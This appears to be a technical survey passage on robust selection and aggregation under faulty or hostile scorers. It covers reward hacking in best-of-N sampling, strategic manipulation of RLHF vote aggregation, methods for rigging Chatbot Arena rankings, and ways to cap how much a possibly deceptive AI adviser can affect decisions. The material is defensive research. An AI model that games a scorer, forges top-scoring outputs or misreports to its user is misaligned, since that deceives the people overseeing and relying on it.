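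Khalaf and colleagues first had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score misleading for the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, soft selection with the best sharpness achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small scorers to imitate a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong, and treated the larger scorer's ratings as the truth. When adding candidates lowered the true reward from best-of-N, well-tuned soft selection kept it at its peak. When the small scorer always disagreed with the large one, the best sharpness was zero, which means ignoring the scores.

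### Pessimism about unusual outputs

A scorer can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the outputs that matter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure its error $\varepsilon$ as the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality over the model's ordinary outputs. They also measure *coverage*, which describes how rare the ideal outputs are. If the ideal rule would draw evenly from outputs that the model produces 1 percent of the time, the coverage coefficient $C$ is 100, and a higher number means that good outputs are harder to find. They prove that for any selection rule, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the model allows, there are cases in which the rule falls short of the ideal by at least

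$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the shortfall is at least 0.05. The errors may all lie in the rare 1 percent of outputs. An overall average error of 0.02 is compatible with an error of 0.2 on those outputs, and no rule can correct that error from the scores alone.

The same reasoning explains why best-of-N gets worse as $N$ grows. Since it can make an output up to $N$ times as likely, an error of $\varepsilon$ on ordinary outputs can become an error of $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ on selected ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that is 0.2 for 100 candidates and 1 for 2,500. But if $N$ is small, the model may not produce a good output at all. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases even the best $N$ leaves a shortfall on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the ideal is on the order of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, those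 are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to ideal under the stronger condition that no single output is far more likely under the ideal rule than under the model.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates how much to search from how much to trust the scorer. It uses a caution setting $\beta$ and works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ outputs and score them.
2. Give each output the weight $\max(0, (s-\lambda)/\beta)$, where $s$ is its score, and set the cut-off $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
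3. Go through a batch of outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary output.

Step 3 is *rejection sampling*. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, so the rule gives no weight to anything below the 80th percentile, and the best score gets a weight of 10. The weights rise in a straight line above the cut-off, so an extreme score can't dominate as it does in soft selection. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$ this rule matches the lower bound, apart from a constant factor. For any fixed $\beta$, its performance also never falls below a certain level, however many outputs the developer draws. But the right $\beta$ depends on the scorer's error and the coverage, which she may not know.

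The table applies the rules to the earlier example, in which the top 1 percent of outputs are worthless. The results for soft selection and pessimism assume a very large number of candidates.

| Rule | Chance of a worthless output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| First output the model produces | 1% | 0.49 |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| Soft selection, sharpness 10.5 | 10% | 0.81 |
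| Pessimism, $\beta = 0.02$ | 10% | 0.84 |
| Random draw from the top 14 percent | 7% | 0.86 |

Quantilizing does best here, but the 14 percent comes from knowing exactly where the scorer fails. If the worthless outputs were the top 20 percent, the same draw would always pick a worthless one. Soft selection does no better than drawing ten candidates and taking the best, and it uses much more computation.

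The measured benefits of pessimism are uneven. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, generate up to 8,192 candidate answers per school mathematics problem. With the weakest of four scorers, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with taking a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and pessimism by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison used the best $\beta$ for each case.

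In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual outputs equally, including unusually good ones. They instead lower each score separately. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal response to ordinary answers, and treat a larger prediction error on a new answer as a sign that it is less familiar. They subtract a multiple of that error from the answer's score, then pick the answer with the highest result.

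On the same kind of mathematics problem, with 512 candidates, ordinary best-of-N was right 71.5 percent of the time and the corrected version 81.1 percent. In one case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was long and wrong, and the correction moved it down to 996th. On a set of harder reasoning problems from another field, ordinary best-of-N fell to 1.7 percent and the corrected version reached 11 percent. Choosing the most familiar answer, without using the scores, did better than both, at 22.1 percent.

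Yu and colleagues' rule is argmax, with no randomness in the final choice. When unintentional scoring errors occur on answers that look unusual, correcting the scores can therefore serve the same purpose as randomizing the choice. Forgery is harder to handle because the correction won't lower the score of a bad answer that looks ordinary. If a forger can write one that scores highest, argmax will pick it every time.

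### A test with simulated robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N and soft selection on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The simulated robot had to do jobs such as putting an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted what each would do and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the chosen sequence for five steps before the next decision, with up to 40 decisions per attempt.

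They ran 60 tasks ten times each and introduced three kinds of error into the scoring simulator. The simulated arm responded too weakly to commands in one case and too strongly in another. In the third, they added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects.

With an accurate simulator, choosing the best of 75 proposals raised the share of jobs completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With the faulty simulators, the averages were 47.0 and 9.1 percent, so most of the safety benefit disappeared. On average, best-of-N still did no worse than the model's first proposal. The clear declines were in particular groups of tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked out after seeing the results. In one group involving human safety, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell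 from 82 percent with 30 proposals to 70 percent with 75.

They then kept 75 proposals and replaced argmax with soft selection, measuring sharpness relative to how much scores usually varied within a decision.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, argmax | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, argmax | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (sharpness 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
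| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (sharpness 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (sharpness 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Khattar and colleagues tried four sharpness settings, and the table shows a different one for each error, selected on the same attempts that measure its success, so the winner's curse applies here too. If the attempts were independent, a gain of 4.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The first two soft-selection results are higher than the 49.8 percent that argmax achieved with an accurate simulator. Luck may explain part of this, but the accurate simulator was also an imperfect guide because it simulated only five steps ahead.

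Soft selection helped least with noisy positions, where the top score was least informative. No rule that relies only on the scorer can remove errors that the scores don't reflect. Khattar and colleagues measured these errors in recorded decisions with noisy positions, considering only proposals that the simulator predicted to be safe. As the number of proposals increased from five to 75, the number of decisions in which the top-scoring one was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Changing the weights on safety and progress didn't reliably help either. It made the robot safer when the arm responded too strongly, but safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 percent when the arm responded too weakly.

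The scorers in this study were faulty but not hostile, and the settings that worked would give little protection against a forger. Suppose a forger controls one of the 75 proposals and raises its score above the highest honest score by half the usual variation in scores. At a sharpness of 16, soft selection would then pick the forger's proposal at least 97 percent of the time.

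## Raters who may vote strategically

Scoring models are usually trained on human raters' judgments, so a rater with an agenda can bias a model before it scores anything. The developer who combines these judgments has only the votes, with no true outcomes to check them against. She can use argmax, which chooses the option with the most support, or probability matching, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of support.

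### Following one rater at random

The simplest way to match is to draw one rater at random and choose that rater's favourite option. Economists call this *random dictatorship*. A rater can't gain by lying, because her ballot matters only if the developer draws it, and then she gets the option she named.

Choosing the option with the most first-choice votes can reward raters for lying. Suppose 45 of 100 raters like A best, 40 like B best, and 15 prefer C to B and B to A. If everyone is honest, A wins. If the last 15 claim to like B best, B wins with 55 votes, and they prefer B to A. Under random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of one randomly chosen rater, the same lie would leave A's chance at 45 percent and shift 15 percentage points from C to B, which would make those raters worse off.

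A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by lying. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more options, a deterministic strategyproof rule that lets every option win must be a dictatorship, in which the same rater always decides. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) states Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every strategyproof randomized rule is a lottery over *unilateral* rules, in which only one rater's ballot counts, and *duple* rules, in which only two fixed options can win. If the developer also never chooses an option that every rater ranks below some other option, only random dictatorships are left. The only one that treats all raters equally draws each rater with the same probability.

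Even this result assumes that raters are never indifferent, but people who compare AI answers often find two equally good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when raters may rank options equally, no extension of random dictatorship keeps both properties, even with a much weaker version of strategyproofness.

The bigger drawback is that random dictatorship can't select a compromise, as *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) points out. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, and an eleventh option is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship never picks the eleventh option, so the average value is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

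The developer could instead draw two options at random and take the one that the majority prefers. This rule, the randomized Copeland rule, is also strategyproof. If there is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, the rule picks it with probability $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of options. With 20 options, that is only 10 percent, but no other strategyproof rule that treats all raters and all options equally guarantees a Condorcet winner as high a probability.

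Gibbard's definition is strict, because it counts a lie as successful unless the rater's ranking shows the resulting lottery to be worse. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) counts a lie only if the rater clearly prefers the resulting lottery. Some randomized rules that meet this weaker definition always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and others come arbitrarily close to deterministic voting.

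### A near tie and a lone saboteur

How much an attacker gains from false votes depends on how evenly the honest raters are split. In this table, the attacker always votes for B.

| Honest votes for A and B | False votes for B | Chance of B if the majority decides | Chance of B under matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 and 495 | 11 | rises from 0 to 100% | rises from 49.5% to 50.05% |
| 60 and 40 | 10 | stays at 0 | rises from 40% to 45.5% |
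| 60 and 40 | 21 | rises from 0 to 100% | rises from 40% to 50.4% |
| 9 and 0 | 1 | stays at 0 | rises from 0 to 10% |

Near a tie, a few false votes can reverse the majority's choice, while under probability matching they shift the probability of each option only in proportion to their share of the votes. If nine honest raters agree and the tenth is hostile, the attacker has no effect under majority rule but gets his way in 10 percent of choices under matching. Over 20 such choices, he has an 88 percent chance of getting his way at least once, which is unacceptable if a single bad choice can be fatal.

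Reversing a near tie does little harm if honest support reflects how good the options are, because the two options are then almost equally good. Suppose an attacker controls 10 percent of the raters, and the honest support for the better of two options is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100 percent. The majority rule then picks the worse option 11 percent of the time, and only when the honest raters are split more evenly than 56 to 44. Matching picks it 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when there is no attacker.

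The case for matching is stronger when votes are nearly tied but the answers differ greatly in value, for instance because half of the honest raters missed that one answer is dangerous. A few false votes could then make majority rule choose the dangerous answer every time. Matching prevents that, but it picks the dangerous answer about half the time even without false votes.

### How reward learning counts votes

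Developers rarely ask raters for a favourite. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard method for training chatbots on human judgments, raters see two answers at a time and pick the better one. The developer then looks for a reward $r_i$ for each answer $i$ such that the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

fits the votes as closely as possible, and trains the model to give answers with high rewards. The formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*.

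*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters disagree, this procedure implicitly combines their views by Borda count, in which each rater gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for the case where every pair is compared equally often. At the best fit, an option's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its observed win rates, and that total is its average Borda score. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher Borda score. Training the model to maximize the reward therefore amounts to argmax on Borda scores, although developers usually soften it with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

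Raters can manipulate the Borda count by *burying* a strong rival, which means ranking it last. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 percent of raters rank three options A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. The table shows the average Borda scores, with a last column added for the case where A's supporters retaliate.

| | Everyone is honest | B's supporters put A last | A's supporters also put B last |
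|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The first lie makes B win instead of A. When both sides lie, C wins, even though three quarters of the raters honestly rank it last.

Burying A helps B's supporters here only because the option with the highest score always wins. Suppose the developer instead draws a random pair of options and a random rater, and chooses whichever of the two that rater prefers. Each option's chance is then proportional to its Borda score. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists rules of this type among the strategyproof ones. B's chance is 40 percent whether or not its supporters bury A, and burying A only moves 15 percentage points from A, their second choice, to C, their last. So with the same scores, lying helps B's supporters under argmax but hurts them under the lottery. However, the lottery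 leaves C a 17 percent chance even when everyone is honest, and with 20 options it can't give any option more than 10 percent.

Raters can also influence the scores without misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how the developer combines their judgments can shape the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide.

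### Randomizing only when majorities disagree

Sometimes no option is a Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A *maximal lottery* handles such cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that, against any other option or lottery, a random rater is at least as likely to prefer its draw as the alternative's. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), it is the only randomized voting rule that satisfies a certain pair of consistency conditions.

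*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes the maximal lottery as the best strategy in a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option more raters prefer wins the difference in votes from the other. Suppose A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 30 and C beats A by 10. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives A 50 percent, B 17 percent and C 33 percent. A player who mixes the options in these proportions breaks even on average, whatever the other player names.

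*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The lottery is therefore not a form of probability matching. With two options, it is the same as majority rule, so a few false votes can reverse its choice when the vote is nearly tied.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model on the same principle, by looking for a way of answering that no other beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that this produces the maximal lottery, even when raters who have no preference pick an answer at random. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far each training method can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. It finds that when raters are honest, no method can have a better guarantee than the Nash method. The guarantee for standard reward learning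 is worse, and exponentially worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

Dishonest raters can still exploit the maximal lottery. Kim and colleagues consider three groups, each with its own favourite. The first group has one percentage point more than a third of the raters, the second has one point less, and the third has exactly a third. The third group is evenly split over which of the other two favourites is better. If everyone votes honestly, the maximal lottery always picks the first group's favourite. If everyone in the third group pretends to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the third group's favourite gets 94 percent of the probability.

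### Shares of support from pairwise votes

Kim and colleagues wanted a rule that gives each option roughly the share of raters who like it best. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but pairwise votes alone don't provide enough information to carry it out. For example, if a third of the raters rank the options A, B, C, a third B, A, C and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. The results are the same if two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A, even though a third of the raters like B best in the first case and none do in the second.

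The votes do set an upper limit on each share. A rater whose favourite is $i$ votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such raters can't exceed $i$'s worst result,

$$u_i = \min_{j\ne i} P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

Kim and colleagues choose each option with probability proportional to $u_i$. With two options, this is the same as random dictatorship, so the lone saboteur's preferred option again has a 10 percent chance of being chosen.

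In the burying example, if raters are honest, the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, which give probabilities of 44, 36 and 20 percent. If B's supporters put A last, A's limit falls to 0.30 and the probabilities become 30, 45 and 25 percent. Burying still helps B, but it only raises B's probability to its supporters' true share, whereas in standard reward learning it raises that probability from 0 to 100 percent.

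In general, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the raters can raise its favourite's probability to at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \le \frac{1+w}{2},$$

where $u$ is the favourite's limit when the group is honest. The simpler bound on the right is weak, since it would allow a group of 10 percent to reach 55 percent. The sharper one comes close to that only when most other raters also prefer the group's favourite to each of its rivals. If nobody outside the group supports it against its strongest rival, the limit is 10 percent.

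A rule that gives proportional shares cannot always choose a Condorcet winner. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and the other 40 percent prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner and must get all the probability, but even a roughly proportional rule must give some to B. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting $\beta$, which makes each option's probability proportional to $u_i e^{\beta u_i}$. At $\beta = 0$ this is their proportional rule, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches argmax on the $u_i$, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

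They tested these rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the chosen film to one picked at random, so a random pick scores 50 percent. The proportional rule scored 59.9 percent. Raising $\beta$ increased this to 77.8 percent, the same as standard reward learning, and the Nash method scored 77.1 percent. The proportional rule therefore improved on a random pick by only about a third as much as argmax did.

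Lying helped much less under their rule. When the supporters of one film voted strategically, that film's probability rose by an average of 0.0611 under standard reward learning, 0.0124 under the Nash method, and about 0.0009 under their rule with $\beta = 1$. Since argmax gives a film a probability of either 1 or 0, the first figure suggests that about one group in 16 could put its film on top by lying. At $\beta = 1$ their rule is still close to proportional, so its win rate was presumably near the bottom of the range.

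They also trained a small language model with the rule but did not test it against manipulation. On invented data about favourite colours, the proportional version won 62 percent of comparisons against the original model, while a version trained with a standard method won 86 percent. The differences were much smaller on more realistic instructions.

### One attacker, many accounts

A guarantee based on shares gives no protection if an attacker can create fake raters. Against nine honest raters under random dictatorship, an attacker controls 10 percent of the choices with one account, 50 percent with nine, and 90 percent with 81. Under majority rule, he controls none of the choices with nine accounts or fewer, and all of them with ten or more.

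Some rules resist fake accounts, but the raters' votes barely affect what those rules choose. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) describes a result by Vincent Conitzer, who worked out every randomized rule that treats all raters and options equally, never rewards extra accounts and never punishes anyone for voting. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and takes the one that every rater prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. In the nine-to-one case, the saboteur's first account would therefore win him half the choices, and a thousand more accounts would not increase that share. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can meet similar conditions, even if fake accounts can only repeat their owner's real ballot.

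Making accounts expensive works better. Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* studies elections in which each extra vote costs something. With two options, the most responsive rule that gives nobody a reason to vote more than once becomes almost certain to choose the majority's favourite as the number of voters grows.

### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores.

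Voters can easily identify the anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used simple statistics on word use to identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95 percent accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, an attacker needed 696 false votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to lift the fifth. The attacker could vote only when the site showed the right model, so the attack required about 45,000 comparisons in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

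Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use nearly every comparison to raise a model's rank. Because all the scores are linked, an attacker who wants to lift A above B can also vote against B when B is compared with a third model. In simulations on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

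More recently, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks using about 100,000 votes on 55 models and let the attacker add up to 10,000 more. False votes raised some models by as much as 20 places. Entering ten copies of an unrelated model raised others by up to 15, because if a model usually loses to A but beats B, adding copies of it improves A's score relative to B's. In a third method, the attacker cast no false votes but asked questions in a language that suited his model and voted for the better answer. Questions in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. Combining copies with such questions raised models by up to 45 places. The number of false votes needed grows only in proportion to the size of the leaderboard.

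Random dictatorship would stop the trick with copies, since a copy can take support only from raters whose favourite is the original. It wouldn't stop the slanted questions, because the votes on them are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight.

The top of the ranking can change even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing three well-chosen votes in every 100,000 put a different model first on Chatbot Arena. Those few votes would make a customer who always uses the top model switch completely, but wouldn't affect one who tossed a coin between the two leaders. Tossing a coin would also lose little if the two models are about equally good.

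In practice the main defence is to make voting costly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, mostly to build the program that recognizes models. Accepting each question only once would add about $2.20 per comparison, or about $99,000 for 45,000 comparisons. Logins and limits on each account raise the cost further. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, and its operators knew of no real attempts to rig its rankings at the time.

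### Taking the median

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks for a method that discourages lying without a lottery. It assumes that each rater values an answer by adding up its features, such as accuracy or politeness, with her own weight on each. Existing methods for combining such raters' preferences are easy to exploit. Suppose Ann cares only about the first of two features and Ben only about the second. One answer scores ½ on both features, and another scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first answer has the higher total value, 1 compared with ¾. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as Ben likes it, their weights on it cancel out and the method picks the second answer, which she prefers. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

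Requiring full strategyproofness does not solve the problem, because Gibbard's results apply here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average value. With ten raters that is a tenth, roughly what random dictatorship achieves when it fails to pick the compromise worth 0.99 to everyone.

Their alternative is to estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. If five raters want weights of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a feature, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the last rater claims to want 100. The average would jump from 5.4 to 23.6. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method scores each possible way of answering by the lowest value consistent with the data and picks the one with the highest score.

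A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median, but the bound on her gain halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples. With enough raters and enough data, the result approaches the best possible average value. These guarantees require that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently, so they would not apply if, for example, more accuracy always meant less politeness.

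A lone saboteur can't change the median when nine honest raters agree, and using the median doesn't require choosing at random. But if honest raters are almost evenly split over whether a feature is good or bad, a few false votes can change the sign of its median weight, and the model would then avoid what it had been trained to seek. An attacker with more accounts than there are honest raters can set every median.

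## Rules that cap a source's influence or ask for a check

Randomizing limits how often a hostile source gets its way, which is enough only if the decision maker can survive each time it does. If she follows a hostile source 1 percent of the time and a single success ruins her, her chance of ruin over 100 rounds is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep that chance below 1 percent, she could follow the source only about once in 10,000 rounds.

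Low regret doesn't ensure survival, because a fatal error counts as only one error. Phasing the source out slowly doesn't work either. If she follows it with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, starting in round 2, her chance of surviving to the end of round 100 is 1 percent. With $1/t^2$ instead, her chance of surviving never falls below one half. Under argmax, she survives until the first time the hostile source ranks first.

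Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to the assumption behind most regret guarantees that the learner can recover from every mistake. They replace the sum of payoffs with the product $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$, which the learner tries to maximize. Here $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. A good rule must then keep the total risk small, not just the average risk per round.

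### Clipping extreme advice

A decision maker can reduce the damage by limiting how far any single report moves the decision. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser who is honest with a known probability $\alpha$. He reports what he believes if he is honest and can report anything otherwise. The decision maker maximizes her expected payoff, assuming that a dishonest adviser does as much damage as he can, so she applies maximin only to the dishonest case.

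They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, she acts on a trusted report instead, choosing the one that would serve her best if the original report were true. If the question has two possible answers, the region is a range of probabilities, and she replaces any probability outside it with the nearer end of the range.

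In their example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. Her own examination gives her one probability that the patient is sick, and an AI that reads a scan reports another. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and $\alpha$ is above one half, the trust region runs from $a$ to $1-a$, where

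$$a=\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$, that range is 24 to 76 percent. Suppose the doctor's examination suggests a 20 percent chance of sickness and the AI reports 95 percent. Taken at face value, the two estimates combine to 83 percent, so she would order the tests. If she clips the report to 76 percent, the combined estimate is 44 percent and she doesn't order them. The AI's report can't change her decision when her estimate is below 24 or above 76 percent.

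The table gives her chance of deciding correctly, calculated from the same model.

| Rule | AI is honest | AI does its worst | Average if honest 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Take every report at face value | 83.3% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Toss a coin between those two | 79.2% | 50.0% | 76.3% |
| Clip to 24–76 percent | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% |

Clipping beats the coin toss whether or not the AI is honest. In this example, the expected loss from acting on a wrong probability grows with the square of the error, so most of the loss comes from extreme reports, which are the only ones clipping changes. But even with clipping, a hostile AI lowers her accuracy from 75 to 55 percent, so ignoring the AI is safer if a single wrong decision would be fatal.

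She also needs to know roughly how likely the AI is to be honest, because using this trust region is better than ignoring the AI only if that chance is above 73 percent. And she needs to know what honest reports usually look like, because the region depends on how often an honest adviser is very confident.

With two possible answers, advice is worthless when $\alpha$ is one half or less. A dishonest adviser can report 10 percent when he believes 90, and 90 when he believes 10. If he is as likely to be dishonest as honest, these reversals cancel out the honest reports. With more possible answers, advice can be useful at a lower $\alpha$. If ten answers are equally likely and the adviser knows the right one, a liar has to spread his lies over nine wrong answers, so the answer the adviser names is the most likely one when $\alpha$ is above 10 percent. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with $N$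 possible answers, the threshold above which advice is useful is between $1/N$ and one half, depending on what the adviser knows.

Whether she can use such weak evidence depends on the actions available to her. If she has only two actions and no information of her own, the best rule is nearly always to trust every report or none. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, and the adviser knows which. Investing without advice earns 1 on average. Following the adviser earns an average of 1.5 if he is honest and loses an average of 0.5 at worst if he is not, so she should follow him only if $\alpha$ is above 75 percent.

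### Does the best rule ever toss a coin?

The optimal rule in the doctor's example involves no randomness, but the AI still can't predict her decision because it hasn't seen the results of her examination. Those results serve the same purpose as the hidden card in Bellman and Blackwell's poker game, and Dworczak and Smolin note that she should never share them with the AI.

Randomizing can still help someone who has only a few actions and no private information. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be true. A bet on A wins 1 or loses 3, a bet on B wins 1 or loses 2, and the bettor can also decline to bet. Her adviser is honest with probability 0.8. Half the time he knows the answer, and otherwise he knows nothing.

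Her worst-case average gain is 0.05 whether she acts on every confident report or only on reports of B. It rises to 0.075 if she always acts on reports of B and acts on each report of A with probability 1/2. An ignorant liar picks whichever lie hurts her more. Acting on reports of A only half the time makes the two lies equally harmful, so she gains from honest reports of A without giving him a more harmful lie.

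This fits the theorem. The trust region ends at a 75 percent chance of A, where betting on A and declining are equally good, so a coin can decide between them. Betting half the stake on A would work just as well, so she needs the coin only if she can't divide the bet.

### Limiting what the AI can decide

The decision maker can also hand over only part of the decision. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies someone who doesn't know whether an AI shares her goals but lets it choose which patients to treat. She can fix the number of treatments and restrict the information the AI uses.

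Suppose a treatment would benefit 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500, with each benefit counted as 1 and each harm as −1. A decision-maker acting alone would treat nobody, for a total of 0, because treating everyone would total −100.

If she lets the AI treat 400 patients and gives it unlimited information, the best possible total is 400, when it picks exactly the right patients, and the worst is −400, when everyone it picks is harmed. Without the limit, it could harm all 500. Limiting the number of treatments reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally, so it never improves the possible gain relative to the possible loss.

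Restricting the AI's information improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose she gives the AI only data that can't be used to identify any group in which fewer than a third of the patients would benefit, and limits it to 150 treatments. In the best case, all 150 patients benefit. In the worst case, 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a total of −50, so her possible gain is now three times her possible loss.

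| Design | Best case | Worst case | Value with 5/8 of the weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 treatments, unlimited information | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| 150 treatments, restricted information | 150 | −50 | 25 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best-case and worst-case pairs that no other design can improve on the *risk-reward frontier*. For patients who are unlikely to benefit from treatment, a designer can reach this frontier by letting the AI see anything that identifies clear benefit but restricting what identifies clear harm. For patients who are likely to benefit, the designer should do the reverse, because the AI's useful task is then to find the few who should not be treated.

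She should also rely on the AI most where the decision is already close. Their example has three age groups, in which 44, 70 and 10 percent of patients would benefit. In their model, she should stop using the AI for the 44 percent group once the worst case gets more than 90 percent of the weight. The threshold is 71 percent for the 70 percent group and 56 percent for the 10 percent group.

She is making a single choice and no opponent reads her rule, so a lottery between designs can't do better than the best design for her weights. If the AI turns out to be aligned, the restricted design leaves 250 patients untreated who would have benefited. She also has to be right about what the data can reveal. If the AI could use harmless-looking data to work out who would be harmed, it could harm all 150.

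The model covers a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems whose values differ from the user's to varying degrees. Delegating every decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense with moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough or gives the user enough options they wouldn't otherwise have.

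### Asking when the sources disagree

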